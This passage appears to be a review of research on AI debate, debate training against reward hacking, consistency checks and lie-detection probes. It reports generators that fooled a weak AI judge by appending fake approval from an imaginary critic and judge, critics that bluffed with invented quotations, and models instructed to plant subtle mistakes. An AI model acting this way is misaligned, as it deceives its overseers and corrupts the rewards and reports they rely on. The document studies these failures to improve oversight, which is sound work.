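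In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model called the proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. The same model also plays a critic that says whether it agrees with the solution and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. This setup doesn't force either debater to defend a wrong answer. The consultancy version leaves out the critic.

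The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The researchers averaged each judge's accuracy on correct solutions with its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge couldn't score well by approving everything.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the proposer solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in judge's score from consultancy to debate |
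|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The two small changes could be due to chance. With simpler instructions for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure.

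Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the critic had no real advantage. Those judges also often stopped checking the solution themselves once they had a critic. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 82% of the time in consultancy but 31% of the time in debate.

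In all five pairs, either the critic was better and the judge kept checking, or neither was true, so the experiment can't separate the two conditions. Elasky and colleagues also caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

Every strong model was better at checking solutions than at finding them, including those in the two pairs where debate failed. So debate can fail even when checking is easier than solving. A critic adds little if the judge can already check solutions just as well.

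Where debate helped, judges approved fewer incorrect solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later replies left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged.

This is good evidence that a capable critic can expose mistakes with little effort, at least in code and logic. It is much weaker evidence about lies, because the experimenters never asked the proposer to defend a solution it had identified as wrong. A proposer that had identified a flaw might have hidden it better.

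### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and model judges on 100 science and technology questions that most people know little about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. In one debate, one side had to argue that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other that the country funded research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable.

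The experimenters assigned the true and false statements. There was no text to quote, so the liar could make up evidence and the judge had no trusted source to check it against. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate or consultancy, and their first choices show how accurate they were without help.

| Judge | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
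| People | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84% | 77% |

The human improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but accuracy started unusually low, at 41%. With two options, guessing again could have raised it to about 50%. The percentages are based on 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the final difference of nine points could easily be chance. Another group read a debate before discussing it with other judges, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% before the discussion began. That increase was in the same direction but wasn't significant after a correction for the number of tests.

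People who judged Khan's debates, which used verified quotations, were right 88% of the time. The questions, debaters and judges were different, so the quotations may not explain the whole gap, but accuracy should be nearer to chance when liars can invent their evidence.

Among the larger models in the table, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly with debate. The accuracy of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could raise their accuracy only a little, and a convincing liar could lower it.

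Carro and colleagues instructed some of the judge models to start with a false belief about the topic, so that they would have something to learn. They told these judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if given strong enough reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13% of the time before debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20%. Some of these results may reflect how each model handled the conflicting instructions.

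The researchers also had panels of model judges discuss the debate, after instructing some judges to start with true beliefs and others with false ones. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that was alone in having the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge that was alone in having the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, and in both kinds of panel the judges were defending beliefs the researchers had assigned them. The result seems to reflect how judges influence each other more than how difficult it is to lie.

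### How good were the lies?

A dishonest debater may lose because the lie is hard to defend, or because the debater isn't very good at arguing for it. Michael and colleagues point out that their human debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up too easily. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right by reading the debates, because they would have to think of a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

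Existing models are particularly doubtful stand-ins for a determined liar, since their developers train them to be honest. When GPT-4 acted as an adviser in Michael's study, it lied so badly that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Khan's team found that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so the team adjusted the instructions and chose more plausible wrong answers to reduce the problem.

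Khan's selection among 16 drafts put some pressure on debaters to win. In consultancy, the same kind of selection made wrong advisers more persuasive by a larger margin than it did right ones, so the models could lie better than they usually did. In debate, where the debaters faced an opponent and quotations were verified, selection helped the honest side more.

But sixteen drafts are a limited search. If one draft in a thousand contained a lie that would reliably fool the judge, the chance of finding at least one such draft would be

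1 − 0.999^16,

or about 1.6%. A model that earned a reward every time such a lie worked could learn to produce it routinely.

In most of the experiments, the researchers also chose which false answer the dishonest debater had to defend. A debater free to choose will look for the false answer that the judge is most likely to accept. Carro and colleagues make this point about their 2026 experiment, which measures how well debate copes with typical false statements rather than the worst ones a debater could find.

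Short debates also limited the liars. Khan's debates had at most 900 words, and the human debates in Michael's study were about as long. That is enough for a misleading quotation or an ambiguous claim, but not for an obfuscated argument with a thousand steps.

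## Training models through debate

If debates are harder to win with false answers than with true ones, rewarding a model for winning should gradually teach it to give true answers. Tests on models that haven't been trained to debate can't settle whether this happens, because those models have never been rewarded for arguing convincingly for false answers.

Training also changes which kind of effort matters, because a model in training doesn't compare the work of lying with the work of telling the truth. It tries many answers, and those that earn more reward become more likely. The outcome depends on whether the model finds a falsehood that wins debates before it learns to be right more often.

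### The first training runs

Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, describes an early attempt. Versions of Claude 2 were rewarded for persuading a judge to choose their assigned answer to a question about a story the judge couldn't read. They became more persuasive, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. When Radhakrishnan trained the judge as well, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, then trained a small model on a similar task and kept the judge fixed. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training advisers without an opponent did not raise it. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before training, while the trained advisers mostly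 repeated themselves. Refutation seemed to contribute little, since judges who read two opposing cases written separately were right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate.

### Picking the best of many solutions

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated them in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one. A weaker model acted as judge and gave the probability that a solution was right. Picking the solution that the judge likes best out of n approximates what training would reward, without changing the model. Picking the most damaging critique does the same for the critic. With enough selection on both sides, the chosen solution is the one that achieves

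max over a of min over c of J(a, c),

where J(a, c) is the judge's probability after reading solution a and critique c. In words, it is the solution that looks best after the worst the critic can say about it.

Arcadia tried this on 28 questions: programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, selection without a critic produced solutions that convinced the judge more often but were less often correct. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critique instead of using an ordinary one made almost no difference on any of the three kinds of question. A rebuttal from the solver helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

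A critic could most easily convince the judge that a program was wrong by finding an input on which it failed. On some questions, the stronger critiques were more effective because they included such an input, but on at least one, even the best critiques did not. The critics also had no private reasoning, so they often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust them.

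One of Arcadia's examples of a successful critique is less reassuring than it looks, because the critic's own figure was wrong and the judge didn't notice. A program had to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point in a star-shaped network. In a very small case, with one point on either side of the start, its formula gives 6. One critic also worked out 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critic worked out 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The right number is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first point and four more on average to reach the other, so the second critic had chosen an input that does expose the program's mistake.

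Selection of this kind can only choose among answers the model already writes, one question at a time, whereas a model in training can also learn a trick that works on every question.

### Google DeepMind's generator and critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a full training experiment at Google DeepMind. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge sets the reward. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is given, in this case the judge's errors. The game has four steps:

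1. The generator reads a competition mathematics problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique, with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The generator's reward is r, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

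If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The rewards add up to 1, apart from penalties for breaking the format or word limit.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles and learns from both. The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and stays fixed during training. On its own, the judge solves about two thirds of the problems. The generator starts slightly below that level and soon surpasses it. The researchers use the true answers only to measure accuracy.

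For comparison, they also trained a generator without a critic, and another rewarded for matching the true answers. The second shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

| Training | Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | The judge | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Debate | The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
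| True answers | An answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The two-point gain is small and comes from three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues also say that their statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, and so overstate how certain the difference is.

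They consider the last column more important. Developers who need an AI judge usually have no answer key, so they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

### How the generator fooled the judge

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had begun to add remarks, written as if by the judge or an absent critic, declaring the solution sound. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The generator also wrote in a very authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

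In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile at various times during the day, and the secretary types whichever is on top when there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters?

The generator's solution counted 2^7 = 128 possibilities because each of the first seven letters is either still on the pile or not. This count assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first, but letter 9 may already have been typed, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, which makes the correct total 704. After the solution, the generator added a long passage in which an imaginary critic finds no flaws and an imaginary judge approves, including the words "Easy win",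 and the real judge accepted the answer of 128.

Nothing in this solution suggests that the generator gave a wrong answer deliberately. It looks more like a hasty guess with a lot of self-praise. A deliberate liar has to do extra work to keep a false story consistent with the facts, but praise from an imaginary judge takes the same work to write whether the answer is right or wrong.

The arithmetic of the reward shows why training favours such a trick. Suppose the generator is right on 70% of problems, and the judge accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones. The average reward is

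0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.76.

The generator's reward rises to 0.80 if it learns enough mathematics to be right on 75% of problems, and to 0.94 if it instead learns a trick that makes the judge accept 80% of wrong answers.

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind also trained generators on only a fifth of the problems. Reward on new problems fell much more for the generator learning from true answers than for the one learning from the judge. They conclude that learning to convince a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning to solve them. They suggest that this is because the judge makes similar errors on all questions, whereas each kind of problem needs its own mathematics.

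### What changed with a critic

When the game included a critic, the generator did not use the same tricks late in training, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. The judge kept checking solutions step by step.

In one debate, the generator had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It assumed that a certain sum could fall to a limit it had calculated. In fewer than a hundred words, the critic pointed out that the sum can't get that low, because at this limit an equation that must have three real solutions has only one. The judge worked through the algebra at great length, agreed, and ruled against the generator. In another debate, the generator was right, but the critic claimed that it had contradicted itself about a special case. The judge checked the case and rejected the objection.

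Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. To check for this, the DeepMind team had generators play against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. They found no clear cycle. Both sides improved at first, then seemed to stop improving at about the time accuracy levelled off.

The critic apparently had to learn alongside the generator. In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, debate did no better than training without a critic. In Arcadia's results, by contrast, an ordinary critic worked about as well as a carefully selected one. The difference may be because a generator in a long training run has time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks, while a generator that picks from a small set of solutions does not.

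The team also tried two methods without an opponent. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one. The generator learned to exploit this even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. In the other, the generator had to write its solution as short numbered steps, which were meant to be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that keeping to the format used capacity the model needed for the mathematics.

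### Models told to give wrong answers

The clearest evidence that falsehood takes more effort than truth comes from runs in which the researchers told the generator to deceive the judge. They instructed it to solve the problem correctly in private, plan a subtle mistake, check that the mistake changed the answer, and then present the result as a sincere solution. The reward still depended only on the judge's verdict.

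At first the generator followed the instruction to give wrong answers, but usually did so badly. It made inexplicable leaps and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the level of a generator with normal instructions. Kenton and colleagues hypothesize that ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was "the easier route to winning".

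This is plausible, because the instructions made lying take more work. The generator had to find the right answer and then hide a mistake, much like the language models that used more reasoning to play a liar than a truth-teller. The judge could also solve many of the problems itself, so a clumsy lie was likely to fail. But the team didn't measure how much reasoning honest and dishonest answers took.

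The generator also returned to correct answers when it had no critic, so debate can't be the whole cause. Without a critic, it learned to ignore the instruction over roughly the first fifth of training, then began to exploit the judge. Giving correct answers was easier than planting a subtle mistake, but once most of its answers were correct, fooling the judge about the remaining problems was easier than learning to solve them.

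Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since an instruction is easier to override than a learned habit. In experiments by Brown, Kirch and colleagues, models that started out answering wrongly recovered more slowly with weaker judges or longer debates.

### Critics that won by bluffing

When the generator's answer is right, the critic can win only by misleading the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accept this as part of the design. Users will see only the generator's first answer, so the critic's job is to attack that answer as hard as possible, and it may lie to do so. They hope that attacks on wrong answers will succeed more often than attacks on right ones.

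In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and their length swayed the judge. The critic soon won on almost all problems, whether the generator's answer was right or wrong. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. When the judge rejects nearly everything, right answers earn barely more reward than wrong ones, so the generator has little to learn from.

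Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The limit also restricts honest critics, who may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake to a judge weaker than either debater, and the judge most needs help with these mistakes.

Instructing the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One version of its instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic instructed to make the strongest case against the solution. It had learned to point out steps the generator had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real.

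The team then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic began making what the researchers call "audacious bluffs". It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question, often in bold or capital letters. In the story debates, software had marked which quotations were genuine. This judge could see the whole solution and could have checked the quotations itself, but the critic still swayed it easily.

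Letting the generator reply to the critique improved accuracy with the weakened judge but not with the normal one. With the weakened judge, accuracy was highest when the generator could reply, lower with a critique alone, and lowest with no critic. The reply brought accuracy almost to the level that the normal judge reached with a critique alone. So when the generator had a turn to reply, it could often refute a low-effort bluff without much effort. However, it also started writing in capital letters and making accusations.

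### Persuading the judge of the truth

In the main experiment, the critic stopped improving fairly early. To find out whether it could do better, the team trained critics on a fixed set of solutions and based their rewards on the true answers.

One critic was rewarded for saying correctly whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. Another was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones. This critic improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its initial view too rarely.

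The model could therefore learn to recognize wrong solutions much faster than it learned to convince the judge that they were wrong. The size of the difference is uncertain because the rewards in the two cases aren't directly comparable. Still, getting the judge to accept a flaw seems to have been harder here than finding it, whereas proposals for debate tend to assume that finding it is the hard part.

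### A similar experiment with a worse judge problem

At about the same time, Wells and colleagues trained a generator and critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, the generator became more accurate, as happened at DeepMind, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer version of the game, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first, then criticize it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

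Accuracy rose while the judge got worse, which is possible because training depends on differences in reward between attempts at the same problem. Learning stops only when the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. A judge that accepts 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones is terrible, but it still gives right answers five times as much reward on average.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of problems and models. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of their easier problems and judge most solutions correctly. To leave room for improvement, they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all the models' parameters.

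Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their game, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word. DeepMind's basic game had both rules too, so they can't explain the difference on their own. The word limit is a more likely explanation, because DeepMind's critics also dominated when they had no limit. Neither team changed one factor at a time, so nobody yet knows how much each contributed. Carro and colleagues, who reviewed both experiments in October 2026, call preventing exploitation of the judge an open challenge.

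### Training under the prover-estimator rules

Better rules might remove the critic's incentive to bluff. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a model with only about a billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate on questions about long stories. In this form of debate, one side splits a claim into subclaims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The debaters settled into strategies that either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful.

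Guan and Hou conclude that an equilibrium favouring honesty is of little use if training doesn't lead to it, and they argue that the small size of their models doesn't fully explain the failure. Their game also used a simpler estimator than the theorem's, which rates every combination of true and false subclaims. Theirs rated each subclaim separately and was trained to match a stronger model's verdicts. The failure is therefore evidence about very weak models playing a simplified version of the game.

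### Tasks without an answer key

Competition problems have a single right answer, so DeepMind could measure exactly when the judge was being fooled. Developers most need an AI judge for tasks that have no such answer, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long records. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges will find it much harder on these tasks to tell a sound argument from one that merely sounds good. A judge can expose an exaggerated objection to a piece of algebra by doing the algebra, but may have no comparable way to check an exaggerated objection to the design of a study.

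The scoring rule also removed one of debate's supposed advantages. In the 2018 proposal, a single exposed flaw defeats a case, so the judge has to examine only that flaw. DeepMind's rule based the verdict on the final answer, which can be right even when a step is flawed. A judge who had confirmed a flaw might therefore still have to solve the whole problem. The rule also gives full marks to a right answer reached by bad reasoning, which would matter a great deal if people wanted to rely on the reasoning.

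The experiment also did not test long arguments. The solutions were short enough for the judge to read in full, so a generator had little room to hide a false step among many correct ones, and a 150-word critique could usually cover the point in dispute.

The researchers also measured wrong answers, which are not always lies. Except in the runs with instructions to deceive, they didn't establish whether the generator believed what it wrote. They have not yet tested whether debate training makes a model less deceptive in other situations. One reason to doubt that it does is that the same model learned to give better answers as the generator and to bluff as the critic.

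For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a much stronger model's verdicts in place of the true answers. This would show whether the small judge was accepting falsehoods that the stronger model can detect, but a falsehood that both accepted would count as a success.

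## Consistency checks

A supervisor without an answer key or a trained critic can still compare a model's answers with each other. True statements never contradict each other, so a model that knows the facts and reports them does nothing extra to make its answers agree, while a model that lies has to make each new answer fit its earlier false ones. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) suggest that such comparisons could expose lies if "it is easier to provide consistent answers when telling the truth", an assumption for which they cite the 2018 debate proposal.

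When two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the supervisor can see this without knowing which.

### How one lie changes other answers

Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to a bridge opening on time and a 40% probability to it not opening on time. A bettor who treated these probabilities as fair prices would pay $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 if the bridge opens on time, and $0.40 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The bettor would spend $1.10 and get back $1, losing $0.10 whatever happens.

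A liar can avoid this loss by changing the second answer to 30%, but more questions would require more changes. Suppose the model really expects a 30% chance that the bridge opens on time, an 80% chance that it stays within budget if it opens on time, and a 20% chance that it stays within budget if it opens late. To claim a 70% chance of an on-time opening, the model has to change several other answers.

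| Question | Honest answer | Answer that fits the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Will the bridge open on time? | 30% | 70% |
| Will it open late? | 70% | 30% |
| Will it be both on time and within budget? | 24% | 56% |
| Will it be within budget? | 38% | 62% |
| Will it be on time, within budget or both? | 44% | 76% |
| If it is on time, will it be within budget? | 80% | 80% |
| If it is late, will it be within budget? | 20% | 20% |

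A liar who forgot to change the fourth answer would give "within budget" a 38% chance and "on time and within budget" a 56% chance, which is impossible. The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of questions, since ten questions form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Some contradictions appear only when the supervisor compares three or more answers.

But the liar can avoid checking all these pairs by replacing 30% with 70% at the start and calculating everything else as an honest forecaster would. This takes the same amount of arithmetic as forecasting honestly.

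### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues ran consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. People can't say exactly how good a position is, but they can recognize changes that shouldn't matter. For example, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't affect a position's score if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Leela scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or reflecting the board changed the score by more than 0.05 on about 20% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 on 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move it put Black's chance at zero.

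Giving Leela eight times as much search cut the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for contradictions found up to nine times as many severe ones as testing boards at random.

They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events. One check compared the probability of an event with that of its opposite, and another compared answers to different wordings of a question. A third used Bayes' rule, under which the chance of A given B, times the chance of B, must equal the chance of B given A, times the chance of A. They counted a failure as strong if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together.

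| Check | GPT-4's strong failures | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite question | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Different wording | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction helped only with the check it was written for, although the researchers consider the increase for Bayes' rule insignificant. A supervisor who trains a model to pass some checks therefore can't assume it will pass the rest.

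In a third test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. The model was more consistent here than in forecasting, presumably because it could apply a simple rule to the few facts in each case. Fluri and colleagues point out that such a rule may still be legally wrong.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

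Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured contradictions by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a forecaster. Their imaginary market adjusts its prices as people bet. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For the bridge forecasts of 70% and 40%, this is about 0.011. For forecasts of 89% and 1%, it is about 0.057, even though both pairs add up to ten points away from 100%. The second pair is worse because the first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the second gives that chance as 1%.

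Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to language models and compared the results with the models' accuracy once the outcomes were known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Across all ten checks, the correlation between betting losses and forecasting errors was 0.62 for questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 for questions based on news articles. But scores on a general-knowledge exam, which doesn't test consistency, predicted forecasting errors almost as well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy exists because better models do better on both.

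Individual checks varied widely in their correlation with errors. A check on conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 on the website questions, while the check on opposite questions had a correlation of −0.36 on the news questions.

The researchers then built a forecaster that generated related questions, answered them, and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks. A forecaster can pass several checks by answering 50% to everything, because the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% and every wording of a question gets the same answer. This forecaster would fail a check on conditional probabilities, because a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B given A imply a 25% chance of both, not 50%.

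### Forecasts from newer models

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed more than half of Paleka's checks on opposite questions. Newer models do much better on simple tests. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) checked whether models gave compatible probabilities to outcomes that excluded or implied each other, and most did very well.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) nevertheless finds that forecasting agents, which can take several steps before answering, still contradict themselves across related questions. For instance, an agent may give a candidate a higher probability of winning by at least five percentage points than of winning by at least one. The results may differ because *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compared possible outcomes of a single event, while the agents forecast each question separately.

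The 2026 work also has a better method than Paleka's for repairing inconsistent forecasts. After the agent answers a group of related questions, a further step reconciles the probabilities using the reasoning behind them. This improved both consistency and accuracy. When two forecasts conflict, the reasoning may show that one of them overlooked something, which the probabilities alone can't show.

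### Asking the same question again

The simplest consistency check is to ask a question several times. If a model picks one of ten dates at random, three attempts will agree only 1% of the time, but if it has learned the wrong date, all three will probably agree. Repetition is therefore much better at exposing guesses than learned errors.

Rewording the question makes the test harder. Fluri and colleagues found strong failures by rewording forecasting questions. When they asked exactly the same question four times, random variation accounted for less than a fifth of those failures, so most came from the change in wording.

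*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses a more demanding consistency check. A model explains a claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false. Told to assume that Sydney is Australia's capital, a model with firm knowledge of the answer will still give Canberra, while an uncertain model may give vague reasons that fit either assumption. This test measures how stable a model's answer is, so a model that gives "Sydney" under both assumptions could also pass.

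Comparing answers from different models can expose a mistake that only one of them makes. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) does this and also varies the question, for example by breaking it into several smaller ones. But models that learned the same misconception will agree on it.

In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025), models wrote true and false statements about films and later judged which were true. Every model was largely, but not perfectly, consistent with its earlier statements. The study distinguishes this consistency from agreement between models, because a model can have an inaccurate picture of a subject and still describe it consistently.

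### Telling a mistake from a lie

Leela was not trained to mislead anyone, and neither Fluri's nor Paleka's team told the language models to lie. The results are therefore evidence that consistency checks catch unintentional errors. The checks may work less well against planned lies, because a liar can prepare for the questions.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tries to detect deception by asking a model a simple question and a harder, related one. Psychologists have found that simple questions, which take less mental effort, are more likely to get truthful answers, so the study treats the simple answer as the model's belief. If the model gets the simple question right and the harder one wrong, the study counts this as deceptive behaviour. The paper acknowledges that the model may instead have been unable to answer the harder question and guessed.

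*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) has a stricter rule, which requires evidence of an intention to mislead in addition to a changed answer or a contradiction between a model's reasoning and its final answer. For example, a model might find in its reasoning that a required check failed, indicate there that the failure should stay hidden, and then assure the user that the check succeeded. *Telling FIBS* (2026) similarly looks for statements that the model believes to be false, and accepts parts of the conversation, such as a tool's output, as evidence of what the model believes.

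To test lie detectors, *Did you lie?* (2026) keeps only trivia questions that a model answers correctly under neutral instructions, then instructs the model to lie or gives it a motive to. Half of these prompts also tell the model to keep up the lie when challenged, for example by repeating it or denying any deception. These prompts come much closer to planned deception than the forecasting tests do, because they prepare the model for the follow-up questions that some detectors rely on. Even so, keeping up one wrong trivia answer is far easier than defending a false account of a large project.

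### Looking for truth inside the model

A model that lies consistently might still represent the truth internally. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find it with a method called contrast-consistent search, which works as follows:

1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
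2. Give both statements to the model and record its internal activity.
3. Subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" statements and for all the "No" statements, to remove the effect of the word itself.
4. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns the remaining activity into a probability that the statement is true.

The training uses no correct answers. If the probe gives the "Yes" statement probability p and the "No" statement probability q, training tries to minimize the loss

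(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

The first part of the loss penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes giving both statements a substantial probability. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.25, and a perfectly confident and consistent probe has a loss of zero.

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to have this structure. The probes averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers used whichever gave the higher accuracy.

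Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in front of the real ones to mislead the models. This reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the probe can recover the truth from a model that says something false. Burns and colleagues did not test the method on models that were actively lying.

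### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question. Suppose half the questions end with "banana" and the rest with "shed". A probe can give p = 1 and q = 0 for every banana question, and p = 0 and q = 1 for every shed question. Its loss is zero, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, even though it has learned only which word ends the question.

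The proof shows only that such probes exist. To test whether training finds them, Farquhar and colleagues added one of the two words at random to prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes learned to detect the word perfectly, and accuracy at telling whether the review was positive fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

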